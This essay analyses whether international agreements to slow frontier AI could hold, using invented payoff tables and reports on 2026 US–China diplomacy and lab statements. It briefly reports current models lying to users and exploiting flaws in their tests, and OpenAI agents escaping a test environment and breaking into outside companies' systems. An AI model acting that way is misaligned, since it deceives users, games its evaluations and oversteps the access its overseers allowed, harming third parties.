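A government that broke an AI agreement might gain far more than Japan could have gained with extra battleships. But the harm from building dangerous AI might also be far larger than any harm the old treaties prevented. People disagree about whether AI is an exception largely because they disagree about how likely that harm is.

### Why AI might be an exception

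President Trump made the argument briefly in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). If he is right, whoever breaks a restraint agreement gains almost everything at stake.

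Writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir makes the case at more length. He focuses on a conditional slowdown of the most capable systems, verified among the few actors able to build them, which he takes more seriously than a crude global ban. He thinks even this slowdown would fail because governments increasingly connect AI with survival and military advantage.

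The winner might also keep its lead, and then nobody could punish it. Some people who want a slowdown share this fear. Amodei called for one in a September 2026 essay. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he described China's taking the lead as a serious threat to Americans and everyone else.

Companies and investors have already committed themselves to AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the stock market's value depends on the expectation that AI will succeed. AI Impacts adds that many researchers have built careers on AI. Scientists made geoengineering research taboo while few people worked on it, and that would be much harder in a field as large as AI.

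AI also differs in that it makes money while it is still being developed. Matthijs Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, observes that the technologies states abandoned on their own tended to require long development, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell until the end. A half-built missile base on the Moon would have earned nothing. An AI company can sell each model and use the money to build the next, so the people asked to stop have more to lose every year.

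Finally, AI restraint may have to work almost perfectly. AI Impacts points out that the danger from most technologies grows with the amount in use. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice the waste of one. A single sufficiently powerful AI system, however, might endanger everyone. The naval treaty survived many overweight cruisers, and the ozone layer survived some illegal foam factories, but a single violation of an AI agreement might do harm that can't be undone.

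These are good reasons to expect that governments would be strongly tempted to defect, but it is less clear whether they would give in. Maas accepts that AI lacks most of the features that made past bans possible, but he finds that states have held back more often than one would predict from their apparent interests, and more often than people expected at the time.

### Three replies

The most important reply is that nobody gets the payoff from a system they can't control. Scher and colleagues argue that AI companies are not on course to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. Present training methods adjust billions of numbers automatically, so nobody can write a goal directly into the system or check what it will do in a new situation. As evidence, Scher and colleagues point out that companies haven't managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting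 flaws in the tests they are given, which ought to be easier problems.

The answer depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

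Another reply is that few states and companies can build frontier AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few firms make. Scher and colleagues therefore expect that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to bring in or restrain everyone else. This would put AI among the small-group cases, where cooperation is most likely in Barrett's models.

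Amir disagrees, arguing that data, algorithms and talent are spread around the world and that inspectors can't examine a model as they would a reactor. Within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. That is good evidence that chip controls can't stop China, but much weaker evidence that a tenth or twentieth country could reach the frontier, since China had money, engineers and an existing chip industry. For the next few years, a model with two main players seems a reasonable simplification.

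The remaining reply is that countries could share the gains, so none would need to win them alone. Some people have proposed replacing the race with a single international project to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues reject this because an international body wouldn't know how to control a superintelligence either, so the disagreement is again about the risk.

### A game with a catastrophe in it

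A simple invented game shows when the control problem is enough to deter a state from building. Two states each decide once whether to build a much more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder gets 10 and its rival gets −5. If both build and nothing goes wrong, each gets 2. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses 40, whoever caused it.

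Suppose first that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent with one builder and 10 percent with two. A lone builder's expected payoff is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. Each cell gives the payoff to State A, then to State B.

| Risk 5% with one builder, 10% with two | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −6.75, 7.5 |
| A builds | 7.5, −6.75 | −2.2, −2.2 |

Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get −2.2, although both would have preferred that neither build. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes among the AI companies. A 5 percent chance of losing control is far too low to make the prize unattractive, so the first reply fails at this level of risk.

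Now suppose the risk is 30 percent with one builder and 40 percent with two.

| Risk 30% with one builder, 40% with two | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −15.5, −5 |
| A builds | −5, −15.5 | −14.8, −14.8 |

Building alone now loses 5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects its rival to build, it still slightly prefers building (−14.8 against −15.5). This is an assurance game, in which the two states can keep an agreement without punishing anyone, provided each trusts the other to keep it.

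States don't need much trust in each other at these odds. A state would hold back unless it thought its rival was at least 88 percent likely to build. But if the odds were 22 percent with one builder and 30 percent with two, it would build if it thought its rival was more than about 32 percent likely to do so. Inspection is therefore still useful even where no state wants to be the first to cheat.

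The result also depends on how much danger a second builder adds. If each project had its own separate 30 percent chance of disaster, two projects would bring the risk to 51 percent. Each state would then prefer to hold back even if its rival built, because joining in would lower its payoff by another 4.

### Why the risk can matter more than the prize

In this game, building alone pays if the risk is below V/(V + 40), where V is the prize for a safe lone builder.

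| Prize for building alone safely | Risk at which building alone stops paying |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 71% |

At a 5 percent risk, a state would want to build alone unless the prize fell from 10 to about 2. If the risk were 30 percent, the prize would have to rise from 10 to more than 17 to make building alone worthwhile. So governments could be quite wrong about the prize and still make the same choice, but raising their estimate of the risk from 5 to 30 percent would reverse it.

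Multiplying the prize by ten has the same effect as dividing the odds of catastrophe by ten, and forecasts of AI's economic value differ by more than a hundredfold, so arithmetic alone doesn't give priority to risk. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a better reason to give risk priority is that a government stands to lose everything it already has. Unless it values winning more than its country's survival, V can't exceed 40 on this scale, and no promise of growth would justify a risk above 50 percent.

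The prize and the risk may also rise together, since a system powerful enough to overpower a country's rivals is harder for its makers to control. If a system offers twice the prize but raises the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 40 percent, building it can be less attractive despite the larger prize.

Companies may tolerate more risk than governments because other people would bear part of the damage. If a company suffered only 10 of the 40 points of harm, building alone would be worth it up to a risk of 50 percent. Making companies pay for the damage would narrow this gap. David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", proposes roughly this when he says that product liability should discipline AI companies, instead of government approval (Constantin 2026, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability could work well for ordinary harm, but a company can't pay out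 more than it owns, and nobody would survive the worst catastrophes to sue it.

### When the two sides disagree

Suppose State A believes the first table, with risks of 5 and 10 percent, while State B believes the second. A will build regardless of what B does. B can see this, and by its own estimates it then loses 14.8 by building and 15.5 by holding back. So B builds too, even though it thinks a catastrophe is 40 percent likely. B would have willingly kept an agreement, but one rival that is more optimistic about the risk is enough to make it build.

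With more potential builders, it is more likely that at least one is optimistic about the risk. Suppose five governments estimate the risk from a lone builder at 15, 25, 25, 30 and 35 percent. Building alone stops being worthwhile at 20 percent, so the first government expects to gain 2.5 by building alone, while the other four expect to lose. The first government therefore builds, even though the average estimate is 26 percent. This is another reason to hope that few countries can reach the frontier.

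Governments can also race by mistake. Two states might both believe the second table is right while each thinks the other believes the first. Each then expects its rival to build, so both build. To avoid this, each state needs credible evidence of what the other believes, rather than better evidence about AI.

### What do Washington, Beijing and the laboratories believe?

Trump's public statements put him close to the first table, and perhaps below it. He told reporters in September that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day, The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he had called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and said he was the only guardrail AI needed. After having dinner with Amodei later that month, he still opposed a slowdown, arguing that strict rules might let China overtake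 the United States (Kitson 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*).

Sacks holds similar views. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". Moriarty (2026) reports, in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that in June Sacks had put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation. Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

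The administration has been more cautious in practice than Trump's remarks suggest. In the summer of 2026 it restricted several frontier models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were evidently willing to impose real costs on American companies. But they acted through export controls, which suggests they were worried about who might use the models rather than whether anyone could control them. Worrying about who might use the models gives a government no reason to stop building its own.

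Chinese leaders talk more readily about safeguards. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His ministry has little reason to please foreign campaigners, so his call is somewhat better evidence of real concern than a summit speech.

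That still leaves open whether China would hold back. A country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down, whatever it believes about the danger. And Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with continued chip controls. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar response from the commerce ministry. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If Beijing shares that view, it will probably be harder to persuade to slow down.

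AI labs have expressed the most concern. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Since then, people who build frontier AI have moved closer to that position. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Axios describes it as the first frontier lab to do so explicitly.

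On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatures, and a later count on Simon Willison's Weblog was 1,324. Signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

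The employees didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter the same way and endorses the request, though he would go further. Since signing committed nobody to giving anything up, the letter is weak evidence that these companies would accept an agreement that required large sacrifices. The signatories were also self-selected, so we can't tell what most of their colleagues think.

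It is better evidence about which game the companies think they are playing. The letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company could say this in either of the two games, because building is the best reply to building in both. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent doesn't settle it, as it falls on both sides of the 20 percent at which building alone stops paying. (The payoffs are invented, and his range isn't an estimate for a single builder, so the comparison is only illustrative.)

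John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter helps create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. If companies are racing by mistake, because each privately wants to slow down but doesn't know that the others do too, a public letter lets them find out. It does much less to slow a rival that thinks the risk is small.

Beliefs can change quickly after an accident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside companies' systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused training because of it. A week later he told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. By September he and Elon Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown.

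Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed such concerns as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest has some basis, since a company that is ahead may gain from rules that keep others behind. Sacks told the companies to slow down themselves and stop asking for anything in return. His advice is poor in the first game, where a company that slows down alone sees its payoff fall from −2.2 to −6.75. In the second game, that company would lose very little.

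### Could side payments make restraint worthwhile?

The fur seal treaty and the Multilateral Fund for ozone paid reluctant parties to hold back. In the case where the two states disagree, A expects to gain 7.5 by breaking an agreement that B keeps, and B expects to lose 14.8 in a race. B could therefore pay A any amount between 7.5 and 14.8 to hold back, and both would prefer this to racing.

A also needs a smaller payment as it becomes more worried about the risk. Its expected gain from building alone is 10 − 50p, where p is its estimate of the risk, so each percentage point added to that estimate lowers the payment it needs by 0.5. At 15 percent, 2.5 would be enough. Persuasion can therefore substitute for payment, and it may cost less.

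But paying a government to hold back gives it a reason to exaggerate its optimism, because the state that seems least afraid gets the largest payment. The payment must also come after inspectors have confirmed compliance, since a state that has already won the race doesn't care about losing a subsidy. A fixed sum will become inadequate as AI grows more valuable, but a share of the later gains from safe AI would grow with the temptation to break the agreement, as Japan's share of the sealskins did.

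Public statements from both countries suggest that the United States would need more persuading than China. It is also richer and ahead in AI, so if American leaders believe they can win safely, it is hard to see what China could offer that would compare with winning. China might in turn ask for an end to the chip controls, which would be a valuable concession but would make it easier for China to build a frontier model if the agreement broke down. Trade concessions outside AI would be safer.

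Side payments look much more useful for countries that have no realistic chance of building first. Those countries give up little by joining, so a modest benefit, such as access to computing facilities, could be enough. Such payments would bring more countries into an agreement between the two leaders but wouldn't keep the leaders complying with it.

### Trade penalties

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing access to supplies and markets. For AI, the obvious equivalent is restricting access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues' draft includes sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. If a coalition controlled the chip supply, a country outside it without its own chip industry would have great difficulty building a frontier system.

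This threat is less effective against China, because the United States has already carried out much of it. Export controls give China no reason to hold back if they stay in force either way. They could become an incentive if Washington promised to relax them in return for verified restraint and to restore them after a breach. In September, Amodei instead proposed continuing the controls alongside the slowdown, which helps explain Beijing's anger.

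The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which weakens the threat each year. And no country has comparable leverage over the United States. Trade penalties could therefore help stop other countries from overtaking two restrained leaders, but they would do less to restrain the leaders.

### Starting small

The United States and China have taken a first step that demands about as little as the ozone convention of 1985 did. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It wasn't clear what sort of incident would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government confirmed these arrangements in nearly the same words,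 according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

In November, shortly before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* 2026). Neither country has agreed to give up anything so far.

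Amir favours measures of this sort because they don't depend on trust. A channel for crises helps both sides avoid a war that neither wants, and an army that lets machines start a battle without permission endangers itself first. He hopes that a record of keeping such promises will make deeper cooperation possible. These measures should last for the same reason that the ban on military bases on the Moon lasted, which is that they require little sacrifice. For that reason, keeping them would also show little about whether either side would make a larger sacrifice.

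Better inspection is probably the most valuable small step, and it is close to what the employees asked for in July. We can add inspection to the first game by assuming that when inspectors catch a cheat in time, its rival also starts building and both end up at −2.2. Cheating is still worth 2.65 if the chance of being caught is 50 percent, but it is worth slightly less than zero at 80 percent, and the break-even point is about 77 percent. Developing ways to monitor chips costs little compared with halting AI, and it would make a later halt easier to maintain even if neither government changed its mind about the risk.

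Advancing in small steps can also make each act of cheating less rewarding. If an agreement lets capability advance in ten monitored stages, a party caught cheating after one stage has gained only a one-stage lead over its rivals, which may be worth a small part of the total benefit. This stops working if AI begins to improve itself so fast that a one-stage lead is decisive.

Time is the main difficulty. The first cuts in CFCs encouraged companies to invent substitutes, but a hotline would not encourage anyone to invent safer AI. Meanwhile, the prize may be growing. If it doubled each year from 10, the risk a government would have to believe in before it lost interest in building alone would rise from 20 to 50 percent in two years. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path to their full treaty, but they warn that delay makes rapid AI self-improvement and the spread of chips more likely,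 and that either could make the agreement impossible to verify.

They also want a draft ready for when leaders become alarmed, which could happen suddenly, as it did at OpenAI in July. But AI Impacts cautions that public reactions to accidents are hard to steer. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to have no reactors at all.
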